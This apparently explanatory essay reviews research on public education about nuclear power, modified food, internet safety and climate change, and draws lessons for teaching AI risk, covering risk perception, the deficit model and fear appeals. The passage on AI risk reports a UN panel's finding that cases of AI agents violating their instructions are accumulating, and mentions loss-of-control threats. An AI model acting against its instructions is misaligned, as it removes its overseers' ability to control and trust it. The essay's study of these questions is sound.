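# What past public education about nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and climate change predicts about teaching AI risk

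## Four earlier campaigns and how their effects are measured

Governments, schools, companies and campaigners use lessons, leaflets, films, advertisements and public meetings to try to change what people know about a technology, how dangerous they think it is, and what they do about it. Governments began doing this regularly in the early 1950s, when the United States started teaching civilians how to survive an atomic attack. Public education about technological risk has since spread to nuclear power, genetically modified food, the internet, climate change and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). People who explain the risks of AI have to decide how much to frighten their audience, who should speak, and whether to present the opposing case. Earlier educators faced the same decisions, and researchers have measured the results of some of them, with very uneven care.

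### The four campaigns

Nuclear teaching began with weapons. The US Federal Civil Defense Administration gave schools drills, booklets and the film *Duck and Cover*, partly to protect children and partly to keep the public calm. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, governments and the power industry added a reassuring message about cheap nuclear electricity. In the 1980s teachers and peace groups in the United States and western Europe brought nuclear war back into classrooms to warn students and sometimes to recruit them. By then nuclear power stations had met opposition that many of their builders had not expected. In *Social Aspects of the Nuclear Power Controversy*, the sociologist Nowotny (1976) listed the explanations people gave for it: the opponents were traditionalists, or hypersensitive people who could not separate reactors from bombs, or environmentalists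 who preferred power shortages to nuclear power. She thought these explanations were partial at best. In her account, the two sides started from different assumptions and gave different weight to the same evidence, and disagreement among experts gave public opposition some of its strength.

Genetically modified food reached American shops in 1994. The audience for public education about it was mostly adult shoppers. Biotechnology companies and their trade bodies paid for advertising and school materials to reassure people, while Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups campaigned to warn them. Several European governments, under pressure from both sides, organised public debates.

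Internet safety education has had the narrower purpose of protecting children. From the late 1990s, police forces, charities and schools taught pupils and their parents rules for going online, such as never giving strangers your address or agreeing to meet them. Later lessons also covered bullying and the sharing of sexual images. In 2008 the US Congress made teaching about online behaviour a condition of certain federal subsidies for school internet access, so a large part of a generation received some version of these lessons.

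Climate teaching has mixed all of these aims. The 1992 United Nations climate convention commits its members to educating the public about climate change, and scientists, ministries, teachers and environmental groups have since tried to inform people, alarm them and enlist them. In 2007 the British government sent Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools in England, and a parent challenged the decision in court, alleging political bias. Opponents have also promoted their views through schools. In 2017 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, began mailing its own book to science teachers.

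### Why the public and the experts judge risk differently

Many of these campaigns assumed that people reject the experts' view because they lack the experts' knowledge, an assumption scholars call the deficit model. Research on risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be, gave an early reason to doubt it. The psychologist Paul Slovic summed up a decade of this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, but the League members ranked them twenty-second.

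The experts' rankings followed estimates of annual deaths fairly closely. Ignorance of the death toll does not explain why the lay groups ranked hazards differently, since they themselves estimated very few deaths from nuclear power in an average year. They were responding to other features of the hazard. When Slovic's team had people rate each hazard on a long list of such features, the ratings fell into two clusters. The first, which the team named "dread", covers how far people see a danger as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, catastrophic, unfairly spread and threatening to future generations. The second, "unknown", covers how far they see it as unobservable, new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Course notes from Sacramento State's *Honors 101* use nuclear power as the example of a dreaded hazard and genetically engineered food as the example of an unknown one.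 But nuclear power scored badly on nearly every feature, since people also saw its effects as delayed and unfamiliar.

AI's place on this map has to be inferred. Loss of control over a powerful AI system would be involuntary, catastrophic and new, and even developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly, so that danger belongs in the same corner as nuclear power. Voice-cloning fraud is closer to an ordinary crime, because it harms one victim at a time, quickly and visibly. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that AI as a whole is also becoming familiar, because for the first time large numbers of people are knowingly using it. Positions on the map can move in either direction. *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines* (Wong and Yang, 2023) points out that the original work found vaccination to be well known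 and little dreaded, but that by 2016 Americans rated it as more dreaded and less well known.

The two-bundle scheme is only a rough guide. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine of the standard scales. Together, the scales predicted about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk between hazards. But a single component dominated by dread accounted for most of this, and questions about newness and familiarity belonged with it at least as much as with a separate "unknown" component. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports stable dread and unknown groupings in three American datasets covering four topics (COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each), plus a third grouping, for half of the topics, made up of lack of control and involuntary exposure.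 Still, if people fear a technology because it is imposed on them and could kill many at once, a leaflet about how few people it kills in a normal year does not address their reasons.

### Four outcomes and four ways to backfire

Whether the teaching worked depends on which of four outcomes the researcher measured. Knowledge is what a person can correctly state, such as how fallout spreads. Risk perception is the judgement of danger, and it has parts of its own. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* traces how researchers moved between two definitions, one limited to beliefs about likelihood and severity and one that also includes feelings such as fear. Behaviour is what a person does, such as changing a password or joining a march. Policy support is approval of a law, ban or programme, whether stated or expressed by voting.

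Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. The outcomes are related (people who see more risk are on average readier to protect themselves), but one can easily occur without the others. A pupil can pass a test on online safety and still send a photograph they were taught not to send. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence a year later, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither figure shows how likely those people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may well call it a priority.

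Backfire, as the word is used here, means an outcome contrary to the teacher's aim. A lesson that changes nothing has failed but has not backfired, and a rise in fear counts as backfire only where the teacher meant to reassure, or where the fear does damage of its own. It takes four forms:

- Belief moves the wrong way. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed American parents photographs of children with the diseases that vaccines prevent, in an experiment published in 2014, the parents came away more inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism.
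- The audience turns away. A householder finds a leaflet on nuclear attack so hopeless that she puts it in a drawer and avoids the subject from then on. How fear does this, and when it does not, is a large research question of its own.
- Opposition to the sponsor grows. The British government published its civil defence booklet *Protect and Survive* in 1980; the historian E. P. Thompson answered with *Protest and Survive*, which became a rallying text for the revived movement against nuclear weapons.
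- A harmful side effect appears, even though the lesson does what it set out to do. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that common measures against false news made people doubt the false stories, as intended, and some true ones as well.

### What each kind of study can show

In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after a lesson. These surveys are cheap and can be run at almost any event, and the organisers of the Harvard event on AI extinction risk used one. They measure change but don't show what caused it. News may have broken between the two rounds of questions, and people who have just listened to a speaker can guess which answers the speaker would like. People who chose to attend a talk on extinction also differ from students who have to attend a class, so the results may not apply to those students.

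In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the lesson. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so a later difference between them is due to the lesson. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich used three online experiments of this kind, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, to compare the effects of different portrayals of AI risk. The usual weakness of such trials is their brevity. Participants read a short text and answer questions within minutes, so the results are little guide to the effects of a term's teaching or to what participants will think a year later. An average can also mislead if a message moves one political camp up and the other down by the same amount.

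To measure effects over years or decades, researchers mostly depend on natural experiments, in which a reform or an event reaches some people and misses others for reasons unrelated to their views. If a country adds a subject to the curriculum in a given year, researchers can compare pupils born just too early to receive it with those born just late enough. The comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else separated the two groups. Reforms also tend to bring new textbooks and new teachers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the effect. Much of the early nuclear record rests on historical accounts, which describe what people did and said at the time but include no untaught group for comparison.

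To compare results across studies, researchers express the difference between the groups in a common unit:

*d* = (average of the taught group − average of the untaught group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose untaught people average 50 on a scale of worry from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A lesson that raises the average to 56 has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, about 62% of the taught group score above the untaught average, a modest increase from the 50% who would without the lesson. If one person is picked at random from each group, there is about a 58% chance that the taught person is the more worried of the two.

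The same shift has a larger proportional effect at the top of the scale, where it raises the share of people scoring above 90 from about 2.3% without teaching to about 4.5% with it. A lesson with a small average effect on worry could therefore nearly double the number of very frightened children, and a study that reported only the average would miss this. Small studies can't measure even the average precisely. The margin of error on *d* is roughly ±0.4 with 50 people in each group, so a measured effect of 0.3 may be due to chance, but it falls to about ±0.04 with 5,000 in each.

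### What "AI risk" covers, and why there is no single number to teach

Researchers need some idea of the right answer to measure whether a lesson informed people, and the earlier subjects differ in how clear that answer is. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and the main scientific academies have found no greater danger to health in approved genetically modified crops than in conventional ones. Researchers can mark answers on those points right or wrong, but fewer questions about AI risk have agreed answers.

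The term "AI risk" covers very different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose systems into malicious use (fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (from invented facts to systems operating outside anyone's control) and systemic effects such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement. A simpler division between present harms and catastrophic risk is often more useful for teaching. Present AI harms are those that AI already does or is about to do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes among them sexual imagery made without consent, cyberattacks, and deaths linked to chatbots that echoed their users' beliefs. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility of deaths or loss of human control on a very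 large scale, up to extinction. The evidence on catastrophic risk is thinner but changing. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems available then could not yet cause a loss of control. In July, the UN panel wrote that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that cases of AI agents violating their instructions were accumulating.

Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years, if current practices continued, was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The threshold for a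 catastrophe was fairly low, since either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars qualified. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, 800 million deaths in one case, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The 272 experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. When asked for their top three concerns, only 27% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

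Some of the disagreement among experts is about what kind of technology AI is, not only how likely the risks are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Nowotny's two sides had similarly started from different assumptions about reactors. Still, 78% of the experts Field surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters rate large-scale AI risks as likelier than experts do but rank them in a similar order. Because the rankings are similar, and expert estimates depend heavily on which experts a teacher consults, the public does not simply need correcting towards the experts.

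A change in how dangerous people think a technology is does not by itself show that a lesson informed them. Better tests are whether they can tell documented harms from forecast ones, whether they know roughly how much expert estimates vary and what divides the two camps, and whether they can name a step that they or their government could take.

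## Does teaching the facts change attitudes?

The deficit model holds that people oppose a technology because they fear it, and fear it because they do not understand it. It predicts that teaching them about the technology will remove their fear and lead them to accept it. Each step can fail separately. Pupils may learn nothing from a lesson, learn the science and stay afraid, or lose their fear and still object because they dislike the companies involved. Even if the model is right about why people oppose a technology, teaching could fail if the people who know least are the least willing to sit through a lesson.

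*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces the model to the 1980s, when surveys showed that most Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments feared that a suspicious public would cost them research funds. Critics, many of whom preferred interviews to quizzes, replied that people bring their own knowledge to such questions and judge a technology partly by whether they trust its makers and regulators. Massimiano Bucchi of the University of Trento, who surveyed Italians about biotechnology, complained in an article from NASW, an American association of science writers, that scientists and policy makers always attribute opposition to lack of information. He gave research on human embryos as his main counterexample.

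Campaigners who want to alarm people often make a similar assumption, that the public tolerates nuclear weapons because nobody has explained what one would do to a city.

### Nuclear power: schooling, safety and oil

Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978) reviews more than 100 American polls about nuclear energy, 27 of them with national samples. In the mid-1970s about 60% of Americans supported nuclear power, 23% opposed it and 17% were undecided. Support was 13 points higher among the most educated than among the least educated, as the deficit model predicts. But the gaps by sex and income were wider. Support was 65% among men and 46% among women, and median support was 61% in the highest income group and 39% in the lowest.

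Schooling is also a poor measure of whether someone knows how a reactor works. It rises with income, so some of the 13 points may reflect income more than knowledge. Less educated people were more often undecided, which is different from being afraid.

The evidence linking fear to opposition was much stronger. When the laboratory's researchers reanalysed two national polls from 1975 and 1976, they found that the best predictor of a person's overall view of nuclear power was whether the person thought the plants were safe. Opinions about radioactive waste predicted much less, because most supporters and most opponents thought waste was a serious problem. Teaching people that it was serious would have repeated what most of them already believed.

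Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, extended the collection to about 230 surveys. In one national poll, concern about reactor safety mattered three to four times as much as concern about waste in predicting whether people would accept a plant within five miles of home. Whether people thought the country needed nuclear power to free itself from Arab oil mattered almost as much as safety. The deficit model leaves out this perceived need, but someone who learns that reactors are safe may still see no reason to build one.

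The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania drew national attention to nuclear reactors. Afterwards fewer Americans were undecided about nuclear power, fewer supported it and more opposed it. Many had probably learned more about reactors in those weeks than they ever had at school, and it made them less favourable. Two years later men's views had almost recovered, but women's had not. Both had followed the same accident, so a difference in available information is unlikely to explain the gap.

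### What people know about science and what they think of it

These nuclear reviews compared people by education. Allum and colleagues compared them by tested knowledge, using the raw data from 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included questions about attitudes and a short quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria". The researchers calculated how well quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education. They reported the result as a standardised coefficient, where 0.10 means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz is, on average, 0.10 standard deviations more favourable.

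The average over all subjects was 0.08. To allow for surveys they might have missed, the team added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero, and the average stayed above zero, at 0.05. It hides large differences between subjects, however. Adding up the coefficients in the team's full model gives the following estimates:

| Attitude towards | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
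| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 (imprecise) | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

People who knew more textbook science were slightly more favourable to nuclear power, but their views on modified food were practically the same as everyone else's. Knowledge of genes predicted views on modified food somewhat better. Allum and colleagues describe this link as about as strong as the one between general knowledge and general attitudes, although by these figures it is only half as strong. Even a coefficient of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the differences in people's attitudes.

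The figure for environmental science may be negative because one of the statements that counted as favourable was that science will solve our environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", which a well-informed person has good reasons to doubt. The deficit model rests on the assumption that the facts favour the technology, and the method of comparing quiz scores with attitudes can rest on it too.

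Knowledge can also strengthen a view without changing its direction. Allum and colleagues cite a British study from the early 1990s in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it. In another British survey, people who knew more tended to have a better opinion of science as a whole but a worse one of embryo research.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) has since confirmed the general pattern in a much larger survey, of 149,014 people in 144 countries. The coefficient relating knowledge to attitudes was 0.158, and people who knew more tended to have a better opinion of science in every country except Morocco. But the knowledge test was a crude set of three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, whether the person had understood a definition of science, and whether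 they had ever heard of a vaccine. The attitude questions were about whether scientists' work does good, and many opponents of nuclear power or genetically modified crops would agree that it does.

None of these surveys shows that teaching people science changes their minds. People who like science may simply read more of it.

### Modified food: three results that seem to conflict

Researchers have studied genetically modified food more closely than most technologies, partly because scientists and the public disagree about it so much. In a Pew Research Center poll, 88% of scientists thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public.

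Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least*, measured both what opponents know and what they think they know. They asked 501 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population, how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it. The participants then marked 15 statements about science and genetics as true or false and rated how sure they were of each answer. An answer could gain or lose up to three points depending on the participant's confidence, so total scores could range from −45 to +45.

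Quiz scores were 1.35 points lower for each step up the seven-point scale of opposition, or about 8 points lower from one end to the other. Self-rated understanding rose with opposition by about 1.6 points on its own seven-point scale, although people with almost no opposition also rated themselves fairly highly. Among the strongest opponents, people with lower quiz scores tended to rate their understanding higher.

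The pattern did not depend on the order of the questions or on people's education, and it appeared again when the team asked about gene therapy. In new samples from France and Germany, strong opponents again thought they knew more, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance. The team also found that opponents of modified food knew significantly less in 20 of the 25 countries in a 2005 European survey. The correlations in that survey were small (−0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany), so there were many well-informed opponents and ill-informed supporters. The team found no such pattern for climate change. Views on climate follow party lines, and on such subjects more knowledge can even increase the disagreement between the two sides.

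Fernbach and colleagues concluded that the people who most need to learn about a subject think they already understand it. They suggested that these people may have to see the gaps in their knowledge before they can learn more.

McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, tested lessons on genetic modification directly. They recruited 231 American undergraduates, who received course credit for completing an online survey each week for five weeks. In weeks two to four, a randomly chosen half studied genes, DNA and the methods of modifying them through videos and graphics already free online. The other half studied nutrition in the same format. Each weekly session took about 20 minutes, so the teaching took an hour at most. The researchers chose material that did not call modified food safe or dangerous, and they encouraged students to make up their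 own minds.

By the fifth week, the students who had studied genetics were 0.41 standard deviations more favourable to genetically modified food than the others, and they saw 0.35 standard deviations less risk in it. About 66% of them were more favourable than the average student in the other group. In a chart from the University of Rochester, where the experiment took place, 40% of the genetics group had a positive attitude, compared with 30% of the comparison group, and 68% would definitely eat modified food, compared with 48%. Most students still had reservations, since only 22% of the genetics group and 16% of the comparison group saw no risk in the food.

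The experiment's main analysis covers only 160 students, about 80 in each group, so the margin of error on the effect of 0.41 is roughly ±0.3. The final survey came only about a week after the last lesson. After three weeks of lessons on genetics, students could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, and a test of automatic reactions, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire, showed no change. The students rated foods they had only read about and did not have to buy or eat them.

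Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer had reported a worse result in 2003. They gave European consumers several kinds of information about the benefits of modified food and looked at their attitudes and product choices. Attitudes did not improve, and people became less likely to choose the modified product. In his 2004 dissertation, *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, Scholderer calls this a "uniform negative effect" because every communication strategy had it. Its stated purpose was to show how Europeans could be convinced that modified foods were acceptable, so by that standard the material backfired.

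### Why the results differ

The first two studies are compatible. Fernbach and colleagues surveyed a population at one point in time, and McPhetres and colleagues changed what some people knew. If opposition rests partly on ignorance of genetics, opponents should score lower on a quiz, and a genetics lesson should soften some of them. We still don't know whether the lesson would work on the most extreme opponents. McPhetres and colleagues found that the students who knew least at the start learned most, and that the change in attitude did not depend on a student's first opinion. But they had not designed the experiment to test this, and their students had course credit as a reason to keep watching, which a committed opponent at home would not have.

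Studies get different results partly because they test different kinds of knowledge. Before their experiment, McPhetres and colleagues gave people two quizzes, one on general science and one on genetically modified food. Among 677 Americans, scores on the specific quiz predicted attitudes to modified food better than scores on the general one (coefficients of 0.22 and 0.14). The same was true in Britain (0.24 and 0.11) and the Netherlands (0.19 and 0.08), but not in a second American sample (0.13 and 0.15), so the specific quiz is likely but not certain to be the better predictor. In all four samples, people who preferred natural food had less favorable attitudes, and this preference was a far stronger predictor than either quiz, with coefficients between −0.41 and −0.55.

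Specific knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Scholderer and Frewer's material was also about modified food. Its purpose was to present benefits, while the American lessons explained a process and left students to judge it for themselves. McPhetres and colleagues think this difference was decisive, and they cite earlier experiments in which persuasive messages left opinions more polarised. The record is less clear than they suggest, because Scholderer presents the data from one of those experiments, published in 1998, as evidence that messages about benefits had partly brought opinions closer together.

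A different explanation is that the material reminded people of an attitude they already had. Suppose a shopper has a mild dislike of genetic modification but seldom thinks about it. She chooses yoghurt mainly by taste and price. In simplified form:

appeal of the product = taste and price + (weight × attitude to modification)

If a shopper's attitude to genetic modification is −2 and its weight in her decision is 0.1, it takes 0.2 off the appeal of a modified yoghurt. A leaflet about the benefits of modification reminds her of the subject and raises the weight to 0.4. If her attitude stays the same, the loss is now 0.8. Even if the leaflet improves her attitude to −1.5, the loss is 0.6, three times what it was before she read it. A questionnaire would record a small improvement in her attitude, even though she had become less likely to buy the yoghurt.

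On this account, the same leaflet would help in a country where most people already liked the technology. Most people in Europe around 2000 did not, and public opposition was strong enough that governments kept new genetically modified foods off the market for five years, until May 2004. American students in the 2010s had heard much less about the dispute and may have had weaker attitudes to recall.

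Scholderer's other work fits this reading. He compared two accounts of how people form a view of genetically modified food. In one, they add up their beliefs about particular products. In the other, which he adopted, their general social and political attitudes shape their opinion of genetic modification, and that opinion shapes their beliefs about each product. If he is right, a leaflet on the merits of one yoghurt would do little to change a shopper's opinion of genetic modification, because beliefs about the yoghurt follow from that opinion. A lesson on what genes are may have a better chance, because it comes before any product or argument.

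McPhetres and colleagues found a small sign of this. Each week the students rated a different modified food. Willingness to eat the food varied sharply from week to week among students who had studied nutrition, but among those who had studied genetics it rose after the first lesson and stayed up. The genetics students seem to have been judging the method of modification, and the nutrition students the individual food.

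Time probably matters too. Three sessions over three weeks give students time to forget, return and fit new facts together, which a single leaflet does not. But more exposure can also make people more sceptical of a technology, as it did for many who looked into genetically modified crops during the British government's 2003 public debate. The American and European experiments differed in length, tone, audience and place, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

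### Explaining how a thing works

The American genetics lessons explained a mechanism, an approach that has done well elsewhere. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark published the best-known work on this approach, about climate change, in 2016. Almost none of the Americans they surveyed could explain how the greenhouse effect works, although most had heard of it for years. The explanation is short. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground. The warm ground gives off infrared radiation, which carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb, so the heat escapes into space more slowly. When people add more of these gases, the surface warms.

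In a series of experiments, lessons on the mechanism of global warming lasting between two and 45 minutes improved people's understanding and made them more willing to accept that the climate is warming. This held for both conservatives and liberals. According to McPhetres and colleagues, Ranney and Clark's explanation was that people who don't know the mechanism lack the basic information they need to understand the threat.

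There may be a second reason. People commonly think they understand things better than they do, whether household objects or government policies. Fernbach and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less confident after they had to explain how these things worked. A teacher who asks people to explain a technology before explaining it to them may therefore reach overconfident opponents, who would only be annoyed by a list of facts. Nobody has tried this on the extreme opponents of genetically modified food.

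Ranney and Clark also raised people's acceptance of global warming by giving them seven striking statistics, without explaining the physics. Misleading statistics lowered acceptance. People were evidently responding to whatever they had just read, so the same method could work for a dishonest teacher as well as an honest one.

Facts about consequences can affect what people want their government to do. In 2023 Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain on how their governments should respond if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Half of them first saw graphics about nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among the Americans who had seen the graphics and 13% lower among the Britons. Fewer than one person in five favoured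 retaliation, so these differences amounted to three percentage points at most. Ingram measured them minutes after people had seen the graphics.

Ingram's graphics made people more wary of using nuclear weapons, while McPhetres's lessons made people less wary of genetic modification. These results are compatible because a lesson changes opinion when it fills a gap in people's existing reasoning, and the direction of the change depends on what was missing. Learning about genes removes some specific fears, such as those based on the belief that only modified tomatoes contain genes, while learning about nuclear winter gives many people a new fear. The equivalent lesson for AI would explain how developers train a model and why they cannot fully predict what it will do. The genetics experiment gives no reason to expect such a lesson to reassure anyone.

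The knowledge in a lesson may not account for its whole effect on attitudes. By the end of the genetics experiment, the two groups differed by 0.51 standard deviations in knowledge. If knowledge changed attitudes at the rate in the first American survey, 0.22 for every standard deviation, that would produce a difference in attitude of about 0.11. The actual difference was 0.41. The experiment was so small that chance could just about explain the excess, and the survey figure is too low because short quizzes measure knowledge imprecisely. But the students still answered fewer than half of the 14 questions on modified food correctly, and spending three weeks with calm, friendly material that did not try to sell them anything may also have changed their attitudes.

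## Fear and the sense that something can be done

Ingram's graphics about nuclear winter taught people a frightening fact, and his results do not show whether the knowledge or the fright changed their answers. Many campaigners have deliberately tried to frighten people. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change beliefs or behaviour by showing a serious threat, and professionals disagree about whether to use fear appeals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a drug prevention group, considers them ineffective. Many writers on climate communication think fear only puts an audience off. The best-known theory of how it might do so comes from health research.

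### Judging the threat, then the remedy

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, called this theory the extended parallel process model. She built it on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. In her account, a reader makes two judgements, one after the other.

The reader first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and whether it could happen to them (susceptibility). A driver who thinks crashes happen to other people stops there and ignores the advice to wear a seat belt. A driver who takes the threat seriously becomes frightened, and her fear leads her to consider the remedy. She asks whether a seat belt would save her (response efficacy) and whether she can get into the habit of wearing one (self-efficacy).

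If the remedy seems equal to the threat, she puts on the belt, which Witte calls danger control. If the threat seems greater than anything she can do about it, she tries to reduce her fear instead, which he calls fear control. She may avoid the subject, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or accuse the road safety campaigners of manipulating her. For the sender, the message has then failed or even backfired. In this theory, fear alone leads people to reject a message, while their thoughts about the threat and the remedy lead them to accept it.

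Researchers turn the model into a score for each reader:

score = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

"Standardised" means measured in standard deviations above or below the average reader. A positive score indicates danger control and a negative one fear control. According to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, people with positive scores can take more information about how serious the danger is, as long as advice comes with it, but people with negative scores are already too scared and should hear only about the remedy.

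Suppose a government posts a leaflet about nuclear attack that tells households how to prepare a fallout shelter. Researchers survey the readers and add up their answers to get a threat score and an efficacy score for each. Threat scores average 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and efficacy scores average 18, with a standard deviation of 5. One reader owns a house with a cellar, and another rents a flat on the eleventh floor. Both score 24 on threat, one standard deviation above average. On efficacy, the owner scores 28, two standard deviations above average, and the tenant scores 13, one standard deviation below.

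- Owner: 2 − 1 = +1
- Tenant: −1 − 1 = −2

The government now issues a more frightening edition with the same advice, which raises both readers' sense of threat by half a standard deviation. The owner's score falls to +0.5, which is still positive, so the model predicts that she will be keener than before to clear out the cellar. The tenant's score falls to −2.5, and he throws the leaflet away. If a survey averaged their responses, the new edition might appear to have made no difference.

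The score can rank the readers of one message, but it cannot show that the message was too frightening. Without standardising, the average reader of this leaflet would get 18 − 20 = −2 and count as too frightened merely because of how the questions add up. Standardising fixes that, but it also sets the average score of any audience to zero, so roughly half the readers will seem to be managing their fear, whether the leaflet was terrifying or dull. A reader who sees hardly any threat and even less of a remedy also gets a negative score, although by Witte's reasoning he is not frightened at all.

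### What happens on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of a comparison group. On average, fear appeals had a modest effect, moving people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the sender wanted.

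The team then tested how offering a remedy changes the effect of a frightening message. Frightening messages did more good when they offered a remedy, but the data did not support the stronger claim that those without one do harm. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

The general claim that "fear does not work" is therefore wrong. The result is also some evidence against Witte's model, which predicts that a message with no remedy will push at least some readers into denial. But the meta-analysis is a weaker test of the model than it seems, because Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained a statement about efficacy, whereas the model is about what readers believe. Most drivers already know that seat belts work, so a gruesome film that never mentions this may still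 leave them believing they can protect themselves. An average also combines people who can act on a warning, like the owner, with people who can't, like the tenant. And only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people were, so most of them cannot show whether people were persuaded by fear.

Other reviewers have applied stricter criteria and been less convinced. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok counted only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. They found a handful, in which a stronger threat improved behaviour only when efficacy was high. Evidence about behaviour is still scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour.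 It found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than those who saw one without.

There is also at least one well-known case of backfire, Nyhan's experiment with photographs of sick children, which *Misinformation lingers in memory* contrasts with Tannenbaum's favourable average. Even if a meta-analysis finds no class of message that backfires on average, a particular message still might.

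Some of the team's detailed results matter for anyone who wants to teach about a catastrophe:

- Fear appeals did better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising. Political campaigning is closer to exercise.
- Messages that stressed the reader's own susceptibility, without stressing severity, improved intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Warnings about nuclear war or extinction tend to have the opposite emphasis. They describe an enormous harm and are vague about whether it will reach the reader.
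- Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. Psychologists had made several predictions about when this would help or hurt, and the data supported none of them.

Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, was more cautious about using fear than the average effect might suggest. She noted in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies had compared more and less frightening material, not frightened people with calm ones. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought training people in the skills they needed would usually work better.

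### Climate change: the evidence that fear puts people off

Most of these studies were about health, where the person in danger is usually the one who can act. That is less often true of climate change. The case against using fear in climate campaigns rests largely on two sources.

The first was Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's 2009 article "Fear Won't Do It". In two British studies, they explored people's reactions to images of climate change, partly through interviews and group exercises. The frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also left them feeling that they could do nothing about it. Pictures connected with everyday life, or with things a person could do at home, engaged people more. This fits Witte's model well. But the researchers worked mostly with small groups and recorded what people said about the pictures. They did not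 randomly assign some people to see frightening images and then compare what the groups did, so their work is better evidence about how such images feel than about their effects.

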